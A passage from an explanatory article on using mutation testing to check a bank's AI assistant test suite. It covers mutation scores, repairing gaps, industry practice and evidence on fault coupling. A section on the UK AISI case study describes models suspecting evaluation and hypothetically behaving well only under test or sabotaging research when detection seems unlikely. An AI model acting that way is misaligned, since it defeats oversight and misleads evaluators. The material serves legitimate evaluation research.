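Under this rule, the suite would almost always detect the mutant with four badly affected prompts. If a defect appears on one prompt in 30% of runs, the suite would detect it about 60% of the time, compared with 22% under the majority vote. Testing a typical mutant takes about 850 conversations, plus 40 for each prompt that the defect affects.

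The mutation score depends on how many times the bank runs each prompt. If the bank follows this procedure for the mutation analysis but runs each prompt only once before a release, the score will overstate how well the suite protects its customers. In that case, the bank should also record how many mutants its release check would have stopped.

To check how well the rule works in practice, the bank should report the false-kill rate, which is the share of baseline copies that the suite "kills", beside the mutation score. If the suite kills none of 20 copies, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes about 60 copies with no kills. For fine-tuned mutants, the baseline copies should include controls trained on harmless conversations.

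The bank should also spread the copies across the whole testing period. *AgentAssay* warns that a supplier may store and reuse replies to identical prompts, or update the model partway through. Either would break the assumption that runs are independent and comparable. If copies start to die in the second week, the bank needs to rerun the mutants tested that week against a new baseline.

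## Computing the score and repairing the suite

Once every mutant has a verdict, the bank can calculate the suite's mutation score. Suppose the bank has now built a larger set of 40 mutants. Five never activated, even with new probes, and the suite killed 28 of the other 35. The score is 28/35, or 80%. Counting the five inactive mutants as survivors gives the worst case, 28/40 or 70%, which the bank should also report.

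A score from 35 mutants also needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

```
[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the share of mutants killed (0.8), n is the number of mutants (35), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 77% plus or minus 13 points, or about 64% to 90%.

That range shows how much the score might change if the bank made another 35 mutants in the same way, from the same kinds of defect. It does not account for kinds of defect that the bank left out or for mistaken verdicts. The breakdown by class shows how much the score depends on the choice of defects.

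| Class of defect | Killed | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted rule | 15 of 15 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Added exception | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| Permission change | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% |

The suite reliably catches missing rules but misses most permission changes, so the bank knows where to add tests. The total would not have shown this. The intervals are wide, but the gap between deletions and permission changes is unlikely to be chance. If both classes were equally easy to catch, all six survivors from the two classes would be permission changes only about 0.1% of the time.

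The total score also depends on how many mutants of each class the tester happened to write, even though this doesn't change how good the suite is. With the same kill rates, 25 deletions, 5 exceptions and 5 permission changes would give a score of 90%, while 5 deletions, 10 exceptions and 20 permission changes would give 63%.

The bank should also list its inactive mutants by class. If all five were permission changes, the worst-case score for that class would be 4 of 15, or 27%.

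### Near-duplicates, weights and thresholds

Suppose a script adds 15 more deletions, each removing the identity rule and a different harmless line. The eight identity prompts kill all 15, and the score rises to 43 of 50, or 86%. The interval narrows to 74–93%, although the bank has learned nothing new about its suite.

Near-duplicates like these are common in ordinary code. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, a study of Google's software, found that on more than 90% of lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of the mutants or none. Edits to the bank's identity rule are less uniform, since different edits need different tests to catch them.

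Identifying duplicates by the prompts that kill them is therefore safer. If every prompt that kills mutant A also kills mutant B, any suite that catches A will catch B, so you can drop B from the bank. This doesn't work for surviving mutants, since no prompt kills them, so someone has to compare their edits by hand.

The score also counts a trivial defect as much as a disastrous one, a problem that weighting by severity addresses. The weighted score is the total weight of the killed mutants divided by the total weight of all valid mutants. If a deletion counts 1, an exception 3 and a permission change 5, the bank's score is (15 + 27 + 20) / (15 + 30 + 50), or 65%. Reversing the weights gives 92%. Because the choice of weights can change the score this much, the bank should fix its weights before the run, base them on the harm each defect could do, and publish the unweighted score as well.

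Larger suites have an advantage, because every extra prompt is another chance to kill a mutant. In *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote test suites for 165 applications from written specifications. Claude Opus 5 wrote suites nearly as large as the reference suites and killed 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote suites about a fifth the size of the reference suites and killed 37.7%, although nearly as large a share of its tests were valid. To compare its 200 prompts with a vendor's 1,000, the bank should draw many random samples of 200 from the vendor's suite and average their scores. This shows whether the vendor's prompts are better or just more numerous, though the larger suite may still be the better purchase either way.

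A pass mark such as 80% means little without the list of defects used to compute the score. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* shows how much a score can change when only the mutants differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one mutant for each of 164 small programs without seeing their tests, and the tests killed 143 of the mutants, or 87%. It then wrote another 164 while able to see the tests. Seven of those would not run, and the same tests killed only four of the rest, or 3%. The bank can use a threshold to compare this year's suite with last year's on the same mutants, but it can't adopt another company's threshold.

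### What to do with a survivor

Seven of the bank's active mutants survived: six permission changes and one exception. The bank should start with whichever of the seven could do the most harm.

Some surviving mutants don't need a new test. For example, a permission change might only let a second tool read the branches' opening hours. The bank can record why it accepts that gap, but it should still count the mutant in the score. Another survivor may not need a new test because a check outside the suite already catches the defect.

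Developers at Google leave many survivors alone for similar reasons. *Please fix this mutant* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2023) followed 2,806 surviving mutants that developers saw during code review. The developers resolved 38% of all mutants and 60% of those that a reviewer had asked them to fix. When they left a reviewer's request unresolved, it was usually because they doubted that a test was worth adding or had postponed the work to a later change. In other cases, existing tests caught the fault, but the mutation system had not run them.

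If the defect matters, the next step is to read the saved replies and tool records to find out why the suite missed it.

| What the records show | What failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No reply or tool call broke a rule | The prompts | Write a conversation that creates the missing condition |
| A reply broke a rule, but the judge passed it | The judge | Correct its instructions, or use a program to check for the violation |
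| The judge flagged violations, but too few for a kill | The number of runs | Run the prompt more often, or write one that triggers the defect more reliably |

*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for code, between mutants that no test reaches and mutants that tests reach but fail to detect. One suite in its experiments executed every line and branch of a function but killed only 4% of its mutants, so more coverage would not have helped.

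The bank's surviving exception, for callers who report a death in the family, went undetected because none of the prompts mentions a death. A direct test would have an unverified caller say that their mother has died and ask for her balance. The underlying rule is that no story replaces the identity check, so the bank should also write prompts from callers who have lost their phone, are in hospital or claim to be police officers. Those prompts could catch exceptions that nobody has seeded yet.

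Every new test must pass on the baseline before it counts. Egashira and colleagues removed any test that failed on the correct program or gave different results across three runs. The bank's assistant varies more than an ordinary program, so the bank should run the new prompt 40 times on the baseline, as it did with the others. If violations appear in those runs, either the expected answer is wrong or the live assistant already has the defect.

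As with policy mutants, the expected answer must come from the bank's intended policy, even if a language model writes the prompt. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examines generated tests that enforce existing faults and accumulate as software changes. The bank would have this problem if it copied expected answers from the assistant's current replies. If the assistant already tells unverified callers the date of their last payment, the new test would require it to keep doing so.

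Finally, the bank reruns the mutant to confirm that the new test kills it. Atlassian, a software company, instructs the language model that writes its tests to rerun the mutants and check that the score has improved. Rerunning the mutants catches tests that look useful but kill no additional mutants. If the bank has changed the judge, the old verdicts on the baseline and every mutant are out of date, but the bank can apply the new judge to the saved replies without paying for new conversations.

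### How Google and Meta use mutants

Google has largely given up on the total score. In *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) explain that calculating it for two billion lines of code would take too much computation, and that they found no way to present it that would help developers decide what to do. Instead, Google shows developers a few surviving mutants during code review.

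At first, developers classed 85% of mutants as unproductive, meaning that the mutant was equivalent or that a test for it would not improve the suite. One such mutant changes the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A developer could write a test for that, but the test would only make the code harder to change. A test that the bank's assistant always greets customers by name would have the same problem.

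Google now mutates only lines that a developer has changed and that tests already execute. It makes at most one mutant per line and skips code such as logging statements. In a sample of 5,000 code changes, conventional mutation produced a median of 820 mutants per change. Allowing only one mutant per line reduced the median to 77, and also skipping uninteresting code reduced it to 7. The share of mutants that developers rated productive rose from 15% to 89% over six years, although they rated only about 3% of the 2.1 million mutants they saw.

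The bank has 40 mutants rather than millions, so calculating a total is practical, and a customer or auditor may ask for one. But the bank should not choose the mutants for that total the way Google does. Google favours kinds of mutant that have often survived in similar code, which is a good way to find gaps but would make a suite look worse than it is.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* describes ACH, Meta's system for generating tests from a written concern, such as a past privacy fault. One language-model agent plants a similar bug in a piece of code, and the system keeps this mutant only if the existing tests miss it. Another agent removes mutants that look equivalent to the original code. A third writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant.

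Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) in late 2024. ACH generated 9,095 mutants that ran and survived the existing tests, and 4,660 remained after the equivalence check. ACH produced 571 tests from these, so most of the suspected gaps remained open. Nearly half the tests (49%) executed no new lines of code, so a team that judged tests by coverage would have discarded them.

Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests. They accepted 73% but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. When they accepted a test that wasn't relevant to privacy, it was often because it covered an awkward case. A team that wants tests for one specific danger should therefore check relevance separately from acceptance.

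The bank could use the same approach with its own incident reports. If an employee once read a balance to a customer's former husband, a language model could write several prompt defects that would let the assistant do the same. The bank would keep the defects its suite misses and write a test for each.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses mutants to test changes before they go live. A language model infers what a change is for and lists ways it could go wrong. The system plants each fault in the old version, writes tests that catch it, and runs those tests on the change. This produced a failing test for 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6% when the system wrote tests from mutants without information about the change.

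Most of those failures were probably harmless. Becker and colleagues asked engineers about 41 of them, and eight were confirmed as real faults, four of which would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. This method would suit a proposal to shorten the bank's fraud instructions. The tester would list what the shorter version might lose, seed each loss in the old prompt, and run the resulting tests on the new one.

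### Tests that fit only the known mutants

If the bank writes tests for its surviving mutants and kills all but the harmless one, the score rises from 80% to 97% (34 of 35). The suite has improved, but 97% is no longer a fair estimate of how it would do on new mutants, because the test writers had seen these mutants. The same caution applies to the score of about 89% that Wang and colleagues' system reached on two collections of small programs, after repeatedly showing a language model the mutants that its tests had missed.

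Tests written for known mutants can also catch new ones. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* found that the more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the fewer new mutants in that file survived. But the old and new mutants came from the same five operators. So the result is encouraging for a bank that expects more deleted rules, but much less informative about kinds of defect its testers have never considered.

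To measure that, the bank should include whole classes of defect that the test writers haven't seen. A colleague who doesn't write tests could build ten mutants with stale text and ten with conflicting instructions, and keep them secret. If the suite kills 9 of these 20 before the repairs and 10 afterwards, most of the improvement is probably specific to the known classes. Holding back a random selection of mutants would be a weaker check, because a secret mutant that deletes the identity rule may be almost identical to a known one.

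A held-back class can serve this purpose only until the test writers study its survivors. After that, it counts as part of the known mutants, and the bank needs a new held-back class for the next round.

Mutants aimed at a suite's blind spots are useful for repairs but unsuitable for this measurement. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, a model wrote 164 mutants with the tests in view, and a much larger set of tests confirmed that 144 of them were real faults that the original tests had missed. When the model couldn't see the tests, the figure was 20. Letting it retry up to twice, with feedback on what had gone wrong, raised the figures to 161 with the tests in view and 137 without. A bank that doesn't want to show its suite to the mutant writer can therefore get many of the same benefits by reporting only the results, though it will need more attempts.

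Even the larger set of tests missed some mutants. One of the researchers examined 65 that survived every test and found that 49 were real faults, nine were equivalent, and seven depended on cases that the specification left unclear. The bank will probably have survivors of that last kind too. If its policy doesn't cover an executor who asks about a dead customer's account, the bank has to settle the policy before anyone can write the test.

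AdverTest, another system from 2026, turns this into a contest in which one agent writes mutants to exploit blind spots and another writes tests to catch them. It assumes that the program is correct, which is risky for a language model. The contest may also miss dangers that neither agent thinks of, so the bank would still need its secret classes.

### What the analysis costs

Most of the computing cost comes from conversations:

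```
conversations = (mutants + 1 baseline) × tests × runs
```

Testing 35 active mutants with 200 prompts and 40 runs per prompt takes 36 × 200 × 40, or 288,000 conversations. At an assumed 2 pence each, including the judge, these would cost £5,760. That figure excludes activation probes, fine-tuning and the time people spend reading survivors.

The bank repeats only the prompts with violations when deciding kills, which cuts the total to roughly 38,000 conversations, or £760, plus 80 pence for every prompt that a defect affects. The bank can reduce this further in several ways.

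**The bank can run the strongest edit to each rule first.** Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) criticises an older tool for testing every variation of a line even after the tests have missed the line's removal. If the bank's suite misses the deletion of a rule, it will almost certainly miss a change from "must" to "should" in it. The bank can postpone the weaker edit until it has written a test for the rule.

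Sampling the mutants helps when a script has produced thousands of similar edits. Studies from 1980 found that tests written to catch a random 10% of a program's mutants were almost as effective as tests that caught them all. But 10% of the bank's 40 varied mutants would be four, too few to cover even its main classes of defect.

For a mutant of the identity rule, the bank can start with the most relevant prompts, which are its account prompts, and stop once they kill the mutant. But it should run the whole suite before recording a survivor, because a defect may show up where nobody expected it.

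After editing the fraud instructions, the bank can limit testing to mutants of those instructions. It should still repeat the full analysis after a model upgrade.

A slower method of making mutants can find gaps in the tests faster. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, a rule-based tool took about 2.4 seconds per mutant on the 164 programs, while GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, which was shown the tests, took 29.7 seconds. But so few of the tool's mutants exposed a gap that it took 54 seconds to produce each useful one, compared with 37 for the language model. The difference is probably larger for the bank, which has to pay for hundreds of conversations to test each mutant, however quickly it was made.

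## Testing whether seeded defects stand in for real failures

If the bank repairs its suite and the mutation score rises to 97%, it knows how well the suite catches mutants, but it wants to know whether the suite would catch the next real failure. Mutants could help with that if they resemble real failures, so that each seeded defect looks like a mistake somebody could make. They could also help if suites that kill many mutants also catch many real failures, whatever the mutants look like.

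The mutation score is useful only if suites that kill mutants also catch real failures, but the mutants don't need to resemble those failures. Deleting the identity rule looks nothing like a faulty update to the account tool, but a test prompt in which an unverified caller asks for a balance can catch both. A realistic mutant is of little use if every suite kills it, because it can't separate good suites from weak ones.

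### What studies of ordinary software found

Much of the early evidence came from one small program. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) studied eight programs in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, but only Space, a C program with 5,905 lines, contained real faults, 38 in total. Test suites caught about the same share of those faults as of the mutants. Hand-planted faults were harder to catch than real ones. Some of the bank's mutants were also written by hand, so its score could understate how many ordinary mistakes the tests would catch.

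Namin and Kakarla later repeated the work on Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation, according to Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014). *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* reports their much larger study of 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, Just and colleagues rebuilt a faulty and a repaired version of the program that differed only by the fix, and prepared the developers' tests with and without the test that exposes the fault. If adding that test killed mutants that had survived without it, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants.

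By this measure, 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Just and colleagues examined the other 95 by hand. Stronger versions of existing mutation operators could have imitated 25 of them, and new operators another seven. They saw no operator that would work for the remaining 63. Most of those were wrong algorithms, but seven came from extra code that the developers had to remove. An assistant has the same kind of fault when someone adds a harmful instruction, as happened to Grok in May 2025, and deleting existing rules can't imitate that fault.

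Four of the 63 faults depended on context. In one, a programmer had forgotten to use a shared function that checks for missing data. Other tests already killed every mutant inside that function, so the test that exposed the fault killed no additional mutants. The bank could have the same problem if it added a feature that emails statements and forgot to include the identity check. Its existing prompts might kill every mutant of the identity rule, and the score would not show that the email feature was untested.

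Even where coupling exists, it involves few mutants. If the new test executed no additional code, it killed two more mutants on average, and 40% of such tests killed none. Just and colleagues had about 640 mutants per fault, all in the parts of the program that the fix had changed. The bank has 35 mutants for its entire assistant, so its suite could have many real gaps that don't affect the score.

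Just and colleagues also compared 35,141 automatically generated suites. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than the suites that missed it, even when the comparison used only mutants in code that both suites executed. But the study did not control for the number of tests, and adding tests raises both a suite's mutation score and its chance of catching the fault.

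Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, separated the effect of mutation score from that of suite size. They pooled the available tests for each program and drew 10,000 suites of random sizes. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. When they drew 10,000 suites at each of several fixed sizes, the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

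When Papadakis and colleagues ranked suites of equal size by mutation score, the top-ranked suites were still clearly better than suites of that size overall.

| Programs | Real faults | Average gain in the chance of catching a fault, top 25% of suites | Same, top 10% of suites | Faults with no significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 231 | 8 points | 11 points | 93 |
| C | 68 | 18 points | 46 points | 9 |

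A gain can be worthwhile even when the correlation is weak. Suppose the top tenth of suites catch a certain fault 40% of the time and the rest catch it 20% of the time. The top suites are twice as likely to catch the fault, but the correlation between being in the top tenth and catching it is only 0.14, because most suites are not in the top tenth and most miss the fault anyway. For the bank, a small difference between two suites' scores is therefore poor evidence that one is better, but a score that is very high for a suite's size is worth having.

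Papadakis and colleagues blame the weak correlations on irrelevant mutants. They measured how closely each mutant's behaviour matched a real fault's with the Ochiai coefficient:

similarity = (tests that expose both) / √(tests that expose the mutant × tests that expose the fault)

If nine tests expose a mutant, four expose the fault, and three expose both, the similarity is 3 / √36, or 0.5. Only about 1% of mutants scored above 0.5, but for half of the faults, at least one mutant scored 0.9 or more. So good stand-ins often existed, but they made up a small share of all the mutants.

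Newer evidence is more favourable to mutation scores in one common situation, when language models write tests from correct code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, which produced 8,268 suites. When the models worked from correct code, mutation scores were a useful guide to which models' suites would catch the real bugs, even with suite size held constant, and size itself made little difference.

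The conflict with the 2018 result may be smaller than it looks. Papadakis and colleagues drew suites at random from one pool, so suites of equal size differed mainly by chance. Suites from different models probably also differ in how skillfully they were written, which is a real difference for the score to measure. A bank choosing between two vendors' suites is also comparing suites from different sources, much as Zhao and colleagues did.

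Their result applies only if the code was correct when the models wrote the tests. If the code might already contain the bug, they consider mutation analysis inapplicable, because it requires tests that pass on the original code, which excludes the tests that expose the bug. The bank would make the same mistake if it threw out every prompt its baseline failed without finding out why.

Support also comes from industry. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* used almost 15 million mutants and past fixes of high-priority faults, and found evidence that the mutants were coupled to those faults.

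### Mutants written by language models

A language model can reproduce mistakes that a fixed list of mutation operators misses. In a case study of four real JavaScript bugs, *LLMorpheus* mutated the repaired program near the developer's fix. For each bug, at least one mutant was identical to the original bug or made the same tests fail.

Another of its examples resembles a permission error in an assistant. A library for compressing folders required write access to folders it only needed to read. The language model generated one mutant that required write access instead of read access, and another that mirrored the developer's own change elsewhere in the file. The rule-based tool used for comparison could not produce either mutant.

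The experiment covered only four bugs and concentrated on code known to have contained one. The models may also have seen these public projects in training. More importantly, if 99 of 100 mutants behave unlike any real failure, as in the 2018 study, the score mostly measures how the suite handles those 99. A model that can write one realistic defect is very useful for finding a gap in the bank's suite, but the average result across all its mutants doesn't necessarily predict how well the suite will catch real failures.

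Researchers already use seeded faults to compare testers. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three software services. An AI verifier working in a fresh context caught more of them than the tests written by the coding agent that built the software, and switching to a verifier from another provider did not increase detection. A company might reasonably reorganise its testing because of this result, but whether the change would help with real faults depends on the same link between seeded and real faults.

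### Should coupling hold for a language model?

The evidence from ordinary code applies best to permissions and tool policies, because conventional programs enforce them. A missing check in the account tool is an ordinary software fault, so a test that catches a mutant with the check removed should also catch many real faults of this kind.

For the model itself, the best argument for coupling is that many different defects cause the same visible failure. An assistant might reveal a balance because someone deleted the identity rule, restored an old one, added an exception or substituted a badly trained model. A test that loads an account, sends a prompt from an unverified caller and uses a reliable judge can catch the leak whatever its cause. On this view, the tester only needs to predict the situations in which mistakes do harm.

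The argument weakens when a defect affects behavior that seems unrelated to it, as the length limit on Claude Code's replies and Grok's instruction to match a post's tone did. A tester who seeds a change in tone and writes a test for tone might never try the conversation in which that change does damage. Nobody can trace how changing a sentence affects a language model's behavior, so even a small edit may have broad effects.

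Defects can also combine with each other and with the model's training. Suppose the prompt contains the identity rule and the account tool also enforces it. Removing either safeguard alone may have no effect, because the other still prevents the leak. The bank would class both mutants as equivalent and leave them out of the score, even though any stranger could get a balance if both defects occurred together.

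The coupling effect is supposed to cover such combinations, but here no simple fault is active for a test to catch. The suite may well contain a prompt that would expose the combination, but a score based on single defects can't confirm that it does.

The tester can seed the two defects together. Trying every pair of the bank's 40 mutants would require 780 more mutants, but the bank needs to test only the pairs in which both changes weaken protection for the same data or action. It should start with the mutants it excluded because a second safeguard blocked the failure.

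Training creates a version of this problem that pairs of edits can't reproduce, as happened with GPT-4o's sycophantic update. If the suite tests for flattery, a weakened fine-tune may imitate the failure well enough, but it doesn't show what unexpected behaviour a new mix of training signals might produce.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model might behave differently because someone is testing it, which ordinary software does only if a programmer made it do so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute looked for this behaviour in four models from 2025. The models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research, but the institute found no sabotage.

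However, the models often suspected they were being tested. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. These figures exclude cases where a model recognised a test but didn't mention it.

Souly and colleagues also tried to find out what made the tests recognizable. They had built a simulated version of Claude Code for the tests, and ran tasks from the institute's real use of Claude Code through it. They then showed models a simulated record and a real one and asked which came from an evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. But all the models rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real use, so the tasks aroused suspicion rather than the simulation.

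The bank could use this method by pairing conversations from its suite with anonymised customer conversations, showing each pair in random order, and asking the model which one is the test. If the model picks out the identity prompts much more than half the time, the bank should rewrite them in the style of its real customers. This result would show that the model can distinguish those prompts from real conversations, but it wouldn't prove that the assistant behaves differently under test.

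If an assistant can recognize tests, it could distort the mutation score in a way that is hard to notice. An assistant without its identity rule might be careful when a prompt looks like a test but careless with customers. The suite would miss the defect, and the activation probe might miss it too, because the probe is also a test. The tester might then exclude the mutant as inactive, which would raise the score.

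Souly and colleagues acknowledge a more serious version of this problem. They might miss a model prepared to sabotage research, because it might act only when highly confident of escaping detection, or wait for some other trigger. The strength of a clean result as evidence therefore depends on how likely the method was to find a problem if one existed.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and gives it a test that harmless models always pass. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance to 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1%. If it catches only 20%, a pass lowers the chance to 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8%, so the tester learns very little. Seeded defects are one of the few ways to estimate that catch rate. But if all the seeded models misbehave openly, the estimate applies only to models that do the same.

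### What AgentAssay's theorem assumes

*AgentAssay* offers a mathematical link between mutation scores and real regressions, which are changes that make an agent worse. It gives a lower limit for the chance that a suite detects a regression:

P(detection) ≥ τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

Here τ is the mutation score, δ is the size of the regression's effect on behaviour, and δ₀ is the average effect of a single mutation. With a score of 80%, the limit is about 51% for a regression as large as an average mutation and 76% for one three times as large. Even a perfect score guarantees only 63% for the smaller regression.

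The proof has four steps:

1. Any real regression is approximately a series of L mutations from the tester's list, applied one after another.
2. The suite misses any one of those mutations with probability at most 1 − τ.
3. The misses are approximately independent, so the suite misses all L with probability at most (1 − τ)^L.
4. The suite misses the regression only if it misses every mutation in the series.

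The first step excludes the failures that testers most need to worry about. For example, no series of *AgentAssay*'s mutations is likely to reproduce GPT-4o's training failure.

The next step wrongly applies an average to every kind of defect. The bank's suite scores 80% overall but kills only 40% of permission changes. For a regression of three permission changes, the chance of missing all three is 0.6³, or 22%, whereas the theorem's method gives 0.2³, or 0.8%.

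It is also doubtful that the misses are independent, since a suite that misses one permission change because it lacks a suitable prompt will probably miss similar ones for the same reason. If the three changes are so alike that the suite catches all or none of them, the chance of missing all three is 60%.

The last step of the proof assumes the coupling effect by ruling out the possibility that one change masks another. But testers need to find out how often such masking happens. The theorem can therefore be used to derive the consequences of coupling, but not to justify accepting it.

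The limit can also never exceed τ. So at best, the theorem guarantees that a suite that catches 80% of mutants will catch nearly 80% of large real regressions. People hope a mutation score means roughly this, and this reading needs evidence.

*AgentAssay* acknowledges that nobody has validated the coupling effect at scale for agents. It calls its experiments initial evidence, but they included no injected regressions. The experiments by Rehan and by Kahani and Bagherzadeh scored suites on seeded defects, which can't show how well those suites would catch past failures.

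### A back-test on past failures

The missing study would apply the methods of 2014 and 2018 to assistants. A group of deployers could do it in six steps:

1. **Collect failures.** For each past incident, recover the faulty configuration and the repair.
2. **Rebuild them.** Put each fault back into one current, sound baseline without any unrelated changes, and confirm that the failure returns.
3. **Make mutants of the same baseline.** The people who write them should not know which failures are in the study.
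4. **Run a large pool of prompts.** Run every prompt on the baseline, the mutants and the rebuilt failures, and save the results.
5. **Draw many suites of equal size from the pool.** Include complete suites from different authors, cut to the same size.
6. **Compare the rankings.** Rank the suites by mutants killed and by past failures caught, with the same rule for detection in both cases.

Saving the results makes the study affordable, because the researchers can score any number of suites without new conversations. With 35 mutants, 12 past failures, one baseline, 2,000 prompts and ten runs of each prompt, the study needs 48 × 2,000 × 10, or 960,000 conversations. At the bank's assumed price of 2 pence each, the conversations would cost £19,200.

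Finding enough failures is the hard part. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 candidate fixes and ended with 357 usable faults, because many old versions would not compile, and in other cases they could not reproduce the fault or separate the fix from other changes. Deployers will probably lose a larger share. A supplier may have withdrawn the old model, and a fault that did harm with that model may be harmless with its successor.

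Suppose that five authors each supply a suite of 200 prompts, with these invented results:

| Suite | Mutants killed, of 35 | Past failures caught, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 9 |
| B | 28 | 10 |
| C | 25 | 6 |
| D | 21 | 7 |
| E | 17 | 4 |

In eight of the ten possible pairs of these suites, the suite with the higher mutation score also caught more failures. In the other two, it caught fewer. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.6. A random ranking would agree at least this well about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the two rankings are related. With 20 independent suites, a correlation of 0.6 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

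Testing more suites doesn't make up for having too few real failures. Suite B catches only one more incident than suite A, and a different dozen incidents might reverse their order. The researchers should leave out each failure in turn and check whether the correlation holds. They should also report how many more failures the top tenth of suites catch than an average suite of the same size, since the 2018 study found that readers who see only a correlation can miss a useful gain.

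The saved results would also show which mutants are most informative. Researchers can calculate the Ochiai coefficient for each pair of mutant and past failure. If permission changes often match real failures and synonym swaps never do, the bank should make more permission changes and drop the synonym swaps. It would then need to check the revised list against new failures, because it chose the list to fit the old ones.

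### What could distort the comparison

Suites with the same number of prompts can still differ in size, because a scripted conversation of ten turns gives an assistant more chances to fail than one question does. The researchers should therefore match suites by turns and runs as well as by prompts. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), which calls the mutation score a contested proxy, compares two software test suites with 4 and 81 tests on one module and 43 and 1,708 on another. Because the sizes differ so much, it also reports kills per test. This measure helps readers see the imbalance, but it can favour a small suite that kills the easy mutants.

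Hindsight can also bias the results. After a well-known failure, test writers add prompts for it, and a language model's training data may include accounts of it. A suite written in 2026 would get credit for catching Grok's failures of 2025 even if its authors could never have anticipated them. The fairest test uses suites frozen before the incident. Failing that, the researchers should remove every prompt written in response to it.

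Differences between judges can by themselves create a correlation between mutants caught and real failures caught. If suite A comes with a good judge and suite E with a poor one, A will catch more of both even if their prompts are equally good. Using the same judge for every suite isolates the value of the prompts. A separate comparison with each suite's own judge shows how the complete products perform, which is what a buyer needs to know.

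The back-test also has problems that no design can remove. It includes only failures that somebody noticed. And because it runs both the mutants and the rebuilt failures under test conditions, it can't show whether an assistant behaves worse with real customers.

The bank can start on a smaller version without waiting for other deployers. It already writes a test for the failure after each real incident. Before adding that test to the suite, the bank can run it on all the mutants that the suite had missed. If the new test kills one, the incident is coupled to that mutant in the sense that Just and colleagues used, and the mutant's survival was evidence of the gap before the incident happened. If the test kills none, the bank may need a new mutation operator.

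The bank should record the result for every incident, including those with no match. If 14 of its first 20 incidents are coupled to a surviving mutant, the share is 70%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 85%. That would be a modest sample from one company, but it would measure the link between the bank's own mutants and its own failures.
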